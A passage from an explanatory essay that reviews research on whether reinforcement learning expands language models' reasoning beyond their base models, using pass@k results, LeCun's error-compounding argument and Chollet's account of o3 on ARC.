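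Their detailed results are less clear-cut than that. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 competition problems. On held-out problems from the same collection, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, three of them above the base. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, all six beat the base model at $k=256$ by about a point or less. So after a short run, the base and trained models score about the same. The drop appears with more training. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

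The fall in pass@k shows that real training makes the model worse at some problems while it gets better at others. If training followed the ideal reweighting formula exactly, it would raise the odds of a correct answer on every problem, and pass@k could not fall at any $k$. A penalty for drifting from the original model should help prevent the losses, but when Yue and colleagues added one, with the same coefficient that DeepSeek used for R1, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower.

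### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k checks only answers, so a model with enough attempts can get one right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of $1-0.999^{1024}$, or 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a score at $k=1024$ can still mean little on this test.

Yue and colleagues knew about this and read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one sound chain of thought. The same was true of 5 out of 6 problems in a filtered AIME set. Programming scores follow the same pattern, and a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

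However, one of the two base-model solutions they print as examples contains two arithmetic errors. The AIME problem describes a town where 900 residents own some of four items, 437 own exactly two and 234 exactly three, and asks how many own all four. After two failed attempts, the model sets up a correct equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Because it subtracts one total from the other, the two errors of 100 cancel, and it reaches the correct answer of 73. A strict reader would reject the solution, though a lenient one could fairly say that the model knew how to do the problem.

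*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, at up to 1,024 attempts. Under ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as before. Under the stricter measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$. The AIME 2025 result matters more because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier tests the difference was small, and on Minerva there was none, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training on a different kind of question.

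They also offer an answer to the worry that a lucky derivation earns the same reward as a valid one. Let $p_c$ be the chance that the model writes a valid chain of thought, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after a valid one, and $\beta$ the chance after a flawed one. If $\alpha>\beta$, valid chains earn more reward on average. For large groups of responses, GRPO's expected weights are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for valid chains},\qquad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for flawed ones},$$

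where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. With $p_c=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the weights come to about $+1.46$ and $-0.36$. So training favours valid reasoning on average even though it never looks at the reasoning. The proof depends on the assumption that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, and Wen and colleagues accept that it can fail when a model has a biased shortcut that happens to give right answers. In their own training run, many correct answers to easy questions still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps, by which time the model was getting nearly all of those answers right.

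The judge is the weak part of the experiment. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, marked the chains of thought. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its hardest verdicts themselves. But DeepSeek had trained the judge on a reasoning model's output, so it could prefer solutions laid out the way such models lay them out. Even with a fair judge, the experiment would show only that sound solutions are much rarer in the base model than pass@k suggests, because the base model's score under the stricter measure was lower than the trained model's but still above zero.

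### Problems the base model never solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can make real gains even while its pass@256 falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems and tracked those the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model became able to solve some of these but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so pass@256 fell.

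Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k. During training, the model typically tries each problem 8 times. If one attempt succeeds, the best estimate of $p$ is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already practically 1. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on the solutions it samples most and make it less likely to try unusual approaches that other problems need. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

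Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this account. When they updated the model only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed, pass@256 on the harder tests rose above the base model's. Their full method gives the most weight to problems with the fewest successes. It gives wrong answers a reward of −1, so when every attempt fails, the update makes all of those attempts less likely. Standard GRPO learns nothing in that case. On AIME 2025, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, though that is only three more problems on a test of 30.

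A model can fail a problem 256 times and still have a nonzero chance of solving it. Suppose that chance is 0.1% per attempt both before and after training. The base model fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and the trained model succeeds at least once 23% of the time. About 17% of such problems will therefore look newly solvable although nothing has changed, and another 17% will look newly lost. Small movements in both directions are therefore weak evidence that training changed what the model can solve. The experiment with restricted updates is better evidence, because the change in pass@256 resulted from a deliberate change in training.

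Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, ran a stricter test, using invented puzzles that are unlikely to appear in any pretraining text. The puzzles are based on four algebraic systems. In one of them, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained the model only on single operations and tested it on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on these. That improvement is too large to be sampling noise.

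The training included no chains of steps, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to higher accuracy on single steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time gets all five right $0.3^5$ of the time, or 0.24%. At 70% per step, it gets all five right 16.8% of the time. In their data, the product of the step accuracies predicted success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. (The next section discusses whether errors multiply like this in general.) The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

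The untrained model in their example succeeds on 0.24% of attempts, which gives it a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. It could already solve the problem by the standard that Yue and colleagues used on AIME, but not by the standard of Wang and colleagues, who treat a model with a success rate below about 2.3% as incapable. The two groups broadly agree that training sharpens what is already there, and much of their disagreement is over how rare success must be for the ability to count as absent.

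Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example $4\times7-(9-5)=24$. A program can list every valid solution, so they could see exactly which ones a model had lost. With Qwen2.5-3B, pass@256 rose from 22.8% in the base model to 59.6% after 50 steps, then fell to 38.5% by step 275. The final model still beat the base, but fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, so much of the early rise may have come from learning how to write an answer down rather than from new mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues found a milder formatting effect. The base model's scores rose on every test when they accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response.

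The solutions that Zhou and Li's model stopped finding were still in the network. Late in training, the model had largely stopped using certain openings. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operator of a solution with one of these openings, the model's rate of completing it rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model was also better at completing solutions from a given opening than it had been early in training. A falling pass@k can therefore mean that a model has stopped using some openings, which is less serious than losing the ability to complete solutions from them.

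Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest gains. They sampled each training problem 256 times to find those at the edge of a model's ability, showed the model a stronger teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times. Across five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 with ordinary RLVR. In 538 cases a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, and 226 of these became solvable. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

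This gain can't all be credited to reinforcement learning, because the comparison with ordinary RLVR changes both the choice of problems and the teacher's solutions. Learning from the teacher's solutions is next-token training on well-chosen text, so some of the gain may come from language prediction. The baselines also look oddly weak. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to mark AIME solutions, solved 0% of AIME 2024 on one attempt here, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH500, where Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%. A short limit on response length or a strict answer format could explain this. If so, part of the gain comes from learning to finish within the limit or use the required format.

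| Study | Model and test | Version | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, held-out competition problems | Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| | | GRPO, step 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| | | GRPO, step 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| | | GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| | | Weight on unsolved problems | 9.9% | 63.3% |
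| Zhou and Li | Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | Base | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| | | PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% |
| | | PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | Base | 1.1% | 40.0% |
| | | Ordinary RLVR | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| | | Curriculum with teacher | 10.0% | 52.2% |

Training with tools may have a different effect. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the number solved within 64 attempts rose from 77 to 81. Training the same model to imitate expert searches on the same data lowered the number to 73. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, which were not part of the training, the count stayed at 84. The rise from 77 to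 81 is suggestive but small. It came from five questions gained and one lost, and a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

### What "beyond the base model" can mean

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this includes every problem with a finite written answer, because every model gives every string some probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random sampling would succeed if the number of attempts, $k$, were astronomically large. So saying that a solution lies outside the base model's support, the set of texts it could produce, can only mean that reaching it would take an infeasible number of attempts.

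The settings for generating text can make a solution impossible to sample even when the network gives it a nonzero probability. Yue and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, used a common method, top-p sampling, with a threshold of 0.95. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. If the model gives one token 96% and another 4%, the second can never appear, however many attempts one makes. A solution that needs the second token then can't be generated, but only because of a setting that the user can change.

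Estimating how many attempts the base model would need to solve a problem is more useful than ruling on whether the solution was already in it. A solution that takes 50 attempts was already there for all practical purposes, but if it would take a billion, knowing that the base model could have written it is no use to a mathematician. Most of the problems in these experiments take between a few attempts and a few thousand, and for those the answer depends on the computing budget of whoever is asking.

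### Getting the ability out without reinforcement learning

If the model gained the ability in pretraining, it should be possible to bring it out with little further training. The best-known attempt is the s1 paper, which antirez relied on. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. It then solved 50% of AIME 2024, and 57% when they forced it to reason for longer. Even at 5,000 tokens each, 1,000 solutions total 5 million tokens, about one three-millionth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain its base model. This supports antirez's view that most of the skill was already in the network.

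But antirez doesn't account for the fact that the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already had further training after pretraining. A Google reasoning model had also written the worked solutions, so s1 learned to imitate a system that had itself been trained on more than prediction. This kind of training is called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every $k$, unlike the models in their reinforcement learning runs. The s1 result shows that a small amount of extra training is enough, but not whether ordinary text could have provided it.

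Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled whole responses from a base model without further training. They drew each response $y$ with probability proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This favours responses that have high probability as a whole, whereas the usual method of lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution for each token separately.

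Suppose a model starts a solution with opening A with probability 0.6 and opening B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, and B has only one. Each complete response through A then has a probability of 0.06, and the one through B has 0.4. With $\alpha=4$, sharpening token by token picks A 84% of the time, while sharpening whole responses picks B 99.5% of the time. If a model tends to concentrate its probability on fewer continuations when its approach is right, sharpening whole responses will find better answers.

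On MATH500 this sampling nearly matched a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning, and it did better on some tests outside mathematics, though it uses several times as many tokens per answer. This result is the most favourable one here to Sutskever's argument because it removes the main objection to pass@k, that a checker has to pick out the right answer. The base model's own probabilities were enough to find it. Still, Qwen2.5-7B solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so the method has mostly been shown to work on problems that were well within reach.

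### Small models and short runs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues say that the cost of reinforcement learning keeps most studies in that range. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which became R1-Zero, has 671 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the base models under their reasoning systems, so outsiders can't measure what those systems learned in pretraining.

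The training runs were also short. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, Chen and colleagues for 140 and Yue and colleagues for 450, against 10,400 for R1-Zero. Longer training could have made the results better or worse. In the short runs, pass@256 tended to fall as ordinary training went on. But Wen and colleagues cite one study that attributes the earlier negative results to runs that stopped too soon and covered only one subject. They cite another that found pass@k gains up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on a set of recent programming problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model.

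It's also unclear how far a recent base model counts as a product of predicting human text. The training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base included some answers written by OpenAI's models, and the same is probably true of any base model trained on the open web since 2023. Some of the mathematical ability that pass@k finds in a base model may therefore come from solutions that people posted from an earlier model, which perhaps learned the mathematics by reinforcement learning. Sutskever's argument, however, was about the data of regular people. A clean test would need a base model trained without any machine-written solutions, and none of these experiments used one.

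## The argument that errors accumulate with every token

Reasoning models still write one token at a time, whichever stage of training gave them their mathematical ability. LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is about this way of writing, so classifying reasoning models as something other than language prediction does less to defend it than it does for any of the critics' other claims. A critic who said that text prediction was an insufficient training objective can point out that R1 had a second one. But LeCun's argument, if sound, applies to R1 as well as GPT-3, because both generate text autoregressively.

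### LeCun's formula

LeCun made the argument in March 2023, in his opening statement for a debate at New York University (NYU) on whether language models need sensory grounding, and repeated it in posts afterwards. Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page whose title means roughly "autoregressive LLMs always go wrong", reproduces the posts. He pictures everything a model could write as a tree that branches at each token, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If $e$ is the probability that any one token leaves the smaller tree, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

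$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

With one error per thousand tokens and a 10,000-token answer, this gives $0.999^{10000}$, or about 0.005%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decay as a half-life of about $\log 2/e$ tokens, where $e$ is the error rate per token. The half-life is roughly 700 tokens at one error per thousand and 70 tokens at 1%.

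LeCun granted that training can make $e$ smaller, but said it cannot eliminate the problem. He added that RLHF may reduce $e$ but leaves token production autoregressive. The same is true of RLVR, so he can't consistently say that reinforcement learning takes a model outside the argument. His remedy was to make LLMs non-autoregressive without losing their fluency. A year later, LeCun (2024) wrote in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture, that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them.

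He had proposed such a redesign in his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which Miranda names as the most-cited source of the error argument. In a passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2022), LeCun wrote that in his architecture, reasoning "comes down to energy minimization or constraint satisfaction". The energy is a number that measures how badly an answer fits the question. The system adjusts an internal representation of its answer until the energy is as low as possible, and only then puts the answer into words.

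LeCun told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that a simple autoregressive decoder could do this last part, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. So his own design would also write its answers token by token. Presumably he expects few errors then because the system has already settled what to write. Defenders of reasoning models can make a similar argument, since these models write the final answer after a long chain of thought.

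Even if the formula is right, it doesn't rule out any particular proof. A model would write a correct 10,000-token answer 90% of the time if its error rate $e$ were about one in 95,000 tokens. Cutting $e$ to a tenth of that would let the model write about ten times as much at the same success rate. To conclude that LLMs are doomed, one must also assume that $e$ can't fall far enough for the tasks people care about, but the Harvard slides give no value for $e$.

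### What the formula assumes

Miranda lists three assumptions: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption", but his Harvard slide from the same month gave the formula without that condition. By the time he spoke at NYU again in September 2025, he had added "assuming independence of errors", as the marketing trade site PPC Land (2025) reported. He still concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

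Independence matters less than this suggests. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ leaves the correct tree, given that every earlier token stayed inside it. The chance of staying inside to the end is then exactly

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t),$$

whether or not errors are independent. The exponential decay follows if every $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive number. That is the important assumption, and whether it holds depends on what counts as leaving the tree.

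Suppose a model writes that $7\times8=54$, notices the mistake two lines later and corrects it to 56. If the tree contains only texts without mistakes, this solution has left it, and a long chain of thought almost certainly will too. If the tree instead contains every text that ends with the right answer, the solution can make this mistake and stay in the tree, and there is no obvious reason why $e_t$ should stay above a fixed number throughout a long draft. LeCun's argument needs both definitions, because leaving the tree is likely under the first but rules out a right answer only under the second.

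Fridman asked whether models might be pulled back towards the truth, since true statements are presumably well represented in the training text. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, called this "a completely reasonable rebuttal". LeCun disagreed with Fridman. He said developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the set of possible prompts is so large that some will always be unlike anything in training, and the model will produce nonsense on those. His examples were prompts with random characters added and questions with a few words swapped into another language. This argument would explain failures on unfamiliar prompts whatever the length of the answer, but it gives no reason to expect answers to familiar kinds of question to get worse as they get longer.

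### When a model can repair a wrong turn

Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula is a model with two states, on course and off course, in which a system that has gone wrong can find its way back. Let $e$ be the chance per token of leaving the right course and $r$ the chance per token of noticing the mistake and returning. If the model starts on course, the probability that it is on course after $n$ tokens is

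$$x_n=\frac{r}{r+e}+\frac{e}{r+e}(1-e-r)^n.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, and the first doesn't depend on length. With $e=0.001$ as before and $r=0.01$, the first term is $0.01/0.011$, or about 91%. On average the model goes 1,000 tokens before a wrong turn and takes 100 tokens to recover, so it spends 1,000 of every 1,100 tokens on course. A run of 10,000 tokens contains about nine wrong turns, but the model is as likely to be on course at the end as it is in a run of 1,000 tokens.

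The result depends on the ratio of $r$ to $e$. If the repair rate $r$ equals the error rate $e$, the model ends on course half the time, and if $r$ is a tenth of $e$, 9% of the time.

Some mistakes may also be permanent. A model might misread the question at the start and never look at it again. The last column of the table shows the results if one mistake in a hundred is permanent.

| Tokens written | No repair | Repair with probability 0.01 per token | Same, but 1 wrong turn in 100 is permanent |
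|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90.9% | 83.1% |
| 100,000 | effectively 0 | 90.9% | 36.6% |

The exponential decay returns in the last column, but it is about a hundred times slower. LeCun is therefore right about the limit if a model makes permanent mistakes at any fixed rate, however low. That limit matters for mathematics only if the decay sets in before the model finishes the problem.

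The two-state model also predicts higher accuracy on questions with a short answer than on proofs. A competition answer such as 73 takes a token or two, so the reasoning model only has to be on course when it stops reasoning. In a proof, a reader checks every line, and the reasoning model can't fix a line after submitting it. If it starts a 500-token proof on course 91% of the time and still errs once per thousand tokens, the whole proof is right about 55% of the time. The true figure should be higher if the model has already worked the proof out in its chain of thought, because copying a proof is easier than finding one.

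### Early replies

The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* and its comments date from when people were comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The post answers a version of the argument by a user called Razied, who thought the problem came from imitation. A model learns from text written by people, but when it generates, it has to continue text it partly wrote itself. In Razied's example, ChatGPT comments on a chess game and wrongly writes that the queen has been captured. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model never learned how to continue from it and carries on as if the queen were gone.

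Razied thought fixing the problem would require a collection of LLM mistakes followed by corrections, many times larger than the internet, which nobody was likely to produce. The post's author replied that the collection might not need to be so large, because a model that corrects small deviations never gets to the large ones. Human language can also describe thinking, so a model might learn general ways of correcting itself from a moderate amount of text. The author admitted that this was speculative.

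One commenter said LeCun was wrong because a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with a right one. The probability of error then rises and falls, whereas in LeCun's formula it can only rise.

Another commenter replied that this refutes the claim about factual errors but leaves a stronger one about probability. Let $p$ be the distribution of human text and $q$ the model's. A text of $n$ tokens that the model typically writes has a probability under $p$ of about

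$$\exp\big(-n\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+H(q)]\big),$$

where $H(q)$ is the model's entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable its text is. Typical human text has a probability of about $\exp(-n\,H(p))$. If the bracket is larger than $H(p)$, the model's text becomes exponentially less probable than human text as it gets longer. The commenter concluded that the model must then work far outside what it saw in training, where nobody should expect it to do well.

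The author accepted the mathematics but denied that it implies incoherent or false text. The objection is convincing because the same drift occurs between two competent writers. If one writes "thus" slightly more often than the other, a long enough text by the first is extremely improbable as the work of the second, though neither has made a mistake.

Reinforcement learning also supplies much of the data that Razied thought nobody would collect. In RLVR the model trains on its own text, including its mistakes. It gets the full reward if it makes a mistake, notices it and reaches the right answer, but usually gets nothing if it fails to notice. Training therefore makes the model more likely to notice its mistakes, without anyone writing corrections by hand. This works only if the model already corrects itself some of the time and a program can check the answer.

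Razied also argues that the problem does not come "from the autoregressive part". Someone who held this view can fairly say that reasoning models avoid the problem because they don't learn by imitation alone, but LeCun can't, because he blamed autoregression and had already said that further training doesn't remove the problem.

### Evidence from reasoning models

Both LeCun's formula and the two-state model can fit a single test score. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of AIME 2024, which fits the formula with an error rate of one in 20,000 tokens, assuming its responses averaged 5,000 tokens. The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when the same model writes more about the same problem. Under the formula, the model can't repair mistakes, so writing more can turn right answers into wrong ones but never the reverse.

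The s1 results go against that prediction, since the model's score on AIME 2024 rose when its developers forced it to keep reasoning. However, the gain was only two problems out of 30. R1-Zero's score also rose when DeepSeek doubled the limit on the model's response length, though some of that gain may come from solutions that the old limit had cut off.

Plotting success against length across many problems would be misleading, because harder problems need longer solutions and a stuck model may keep writing. Long responses would therefore be wrong more often even if length did no harm. Miranda proposes fitting the formula and the two-state model to success rates at different lengths, using a system that has a checker, but reports no results.

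A checker can detect the model's errors for it. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model writes an acceptable step 80% of the time. Without a checker, it gets all 100 right with probability $0.8^{100}$, about 2 in 10 billion. If Lean checks each step and the model has up to ten tries at it, the chance that every step passes is about 99.999%. This overstates the benefit, since Lean also accepts valid steps that don't help complete the proof. It also only partly answers LeCun, because the correction depends on a program outside the language model.

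Models sometimes recover without a checker. In the solution about the town of 900 residents, the base model started again after two failed attempts, but it missed both of its addition errors. So some ability to start again exists before reinforcement learning, but it is unreliable.

Other evidence supports LeCun. On the invented puzzles of Wang and colleagues, multiplying a model's accuracy on the single steps of a chain predicted its success on the whole chain well. That is how unrepaired errors behave, though those chains had only two to five steps. A commenter on the *Contra LeCun* post played GPT-4 against the chess program Stockfish. GPT-4 made legal and reasonable moves for about 25 turns, then lost track of the pieces and suggested three moves, all illegal. It still lasted much longer than GPT-3.5, as one would expect if $e$ had fallen.

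How easily a model can catch its mistakes varies by task. It can quickly check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. In a puzzle that adds letters, a wrong intermediate result looks as plausible as the right one, so the model can only check it by repeating the calculation. Errors should therefore compound more on long tasks that give no sign of a mistake, but much of mathematics does give such signs.

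### LeCun's position since 2024

LeCun's other early objection conflicts with this one. He told Fridman that LLM reasoning is "very, very primitive" because the model spends the same computation on every token, so its total computation depends only on the length of the answer, however hard the question is. In October 2024 he repeated the point in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), saying that LLMs use a fixed number of steps while reasoning needs a variable number. A long chain of thought largely meets this objection, since a model can write 500 tokens on an easy problem and 30,000 on a hard one. But under the formula, the longer response is also more likely to be wrong. At one error in 20,000 tokens, the rate used above for R1-Zero, the short response is right about 98% of the time and the long one about 22%. If the chain of thought helps on hard problems, the benefit of the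 extra computation must outweigh the extra risk.

He also forecast that many systems would plan their answers in the next few years, and told Fridman that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from autoregressive LLMs. OpenAI released o1 six months later. R1, whose design is public, has the network of an ordinary autoregressive LLM and spends more effort on a problem by writing more tokens. Whether that counts as planning depends on whether long reasoning is a kind of search, but the forecast about the blueprint was wrong for R1.

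An earlier forecast has not yet reached its deadline. bitdribble's *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), notes from May of that year, records his prediction that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive LLMs. The notes add that a planner or a chain of thought on top of an LLM can solve the problem. If LeCun said so, he exempted reasoning models from his argument well before they existed. But the note-taker may have added this, and it fits badly with the formula, since a model writes its chain of thought autoregressively too.

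LeCun has changed his position on mathematics. In his 2024 Harvard slides, he listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things autoregressive LLMs are not good for. In a 2026 interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he said that language models do work in coding and mathematics, because reasoning in those domains is done by manipulating symbols. This explanation does not involve $e$ or the length of a proof. It is also hard to reconcile with the formula, which applies to any long answer, including one made of symbols. If the later view is right, the slide was wrong about mathematics, or at least its claim did not hold for the models that followed.

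He told Manyika that systems in which a separate network picks among an LLM's candidate outputs are no longer pure LLMs. But in the same conversation he described training on programs and proofs that a computer can check as something done "in the context of LLMs", and did not suggest that it produces another kind of system. He told Gamble that chain of thought is a very inefficient way of "coercing autoregressive prediction systems" to approach reasoning. By these statements, a single network like R1 is still an autoregressive LLM, so his 2023 argument applies to it.

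LeCun's claims about the physical world do not depend on how a model generates text, and mathematics doesn't test them. At Brown University in April 2026, he called language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He argued that a system should be able to predict the results of its actions before taking them, and dismissed the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. At Sciences Po in Paris that September, he said LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). Neither report mentions errors accumulating as the output gets longer.

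LeCun took the same line in November 2026, after Elon Musk hailed a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's Claude, as the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun replied that there are still no fully self-driving cars, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robots that come close to what an 8-year-old can do (NDTV, 2026). He did not dispute the proof in that post. One user answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun had also used the 17-year-old driver in his 2024 slides, alongside the formula. A correct proof of any length is relevant to the formula, but the claim about driving has to be tested on cars.

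## Whether long reasoning is a search that goes beyond language modelling

LeCun's formula is about long answers, but Chollet's objection to LLMs was about unfamiliar problems. He held that a language model can only reuse methods it has stored, so it fails even on easy problems that resemble nothing in its training. A correct long proof doesn't refute this view by itself, because the proof might use only stored methods. Chollet also said more plainly than any other critic that OpenAI's o3 had overcome this limit, which he attributed to a search over chains of thought. If reasoning models work that way, they differ from earlier language models in how they produce answers as well as in how developers train them.

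### Chollet before and after o3

In June 2024 Chollet told Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, that an LLM is a "big interpolative memory" holding many small solution programs, and that a prompt retrieves one of them. Patel read him a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In a class of 30 students, one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, and the solver must find how many are some other age. The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. A model that has stored the template "subtract the fractions from the total" only has to put in the numbers. Chollet was willing to call this reasoning under one definition. Under a second, which he thought dramatically harder to meet, the solver has no suitable program in memory and must build a new one from pieces of others.

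Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to require the second kind. His best evidence that LLMs lacked it was an entry by Jack Cole, whose model had scored about 35%. Cole trained the model on millions of generated puzzles, then trained it again on each test puzzle before it answered. Chollet said such a model scores 1% or 2% without that last stage.

Patel asked whether the largest model would reach 80% within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but did not rule it out, and said he would want to see how a model had done it. Patel then said that people who believe in scaling see reinforcement learning or extra computation at answering time as a fairly simple addition to a large model. Chollet replied that this addition was "everything" and "the important part", not a technical detail.

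antirez's complaint that critics changed their terms after the fact doesn't fit Chollet well, because Chollet had distinguished LLMs from LLMs combined with search six months before o3. But the distinction was imprecise, since one of his complaints in June was that a model's weights are frozen while it answers, which is also true of R1.

In his analysis for ARC Prize on 20 December 2024, Chollet described each chain of thought as a program in ordinary language that the model writes and carries out. He thought o3 searched over many such programs, presumably with a second model judging them, "in a fashion perhaps not too dissimilar" to the tree search of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and spends most of its effort on those its network rates highly.

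He called this speculation when he introduced it, but by the end of the article he presented the search as fact. His evidence was the scores and the large amounts of text o3 generated, and both are compatible with other mechanisms.

He also named two ways in which o3 fell short of the method he had recommended. Its programs are written in natural language, so they can't be run and tested. He also wrote that o3, unlike AlphaZero, could not learn to write and judge its programs by itself, because it relied on chains of thought written by human experts. A month later, R1-Zero weakened the second point, at least for reasoning models in general, because DeepSeek trained it without worked examples after pretraining, although its pretraining data included many human solutions.

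### The o3 test

ARC Prize later named the December system o3-preview to distinguish it from the o3 that OpenAI released. The main results come from 100 puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish.

| Setting | Score | Samples per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 75.7% | 6 | 335,000 | $26 |
| Expensive | 87.5% | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 |

The costs are rough estimates. ARC Prize has repriced the run twice and now uses OpenAI's price for a later product, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens. Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, gives about $200 and over $20,000. By either estimate, a person cost less than the model in the expensive setting, since ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

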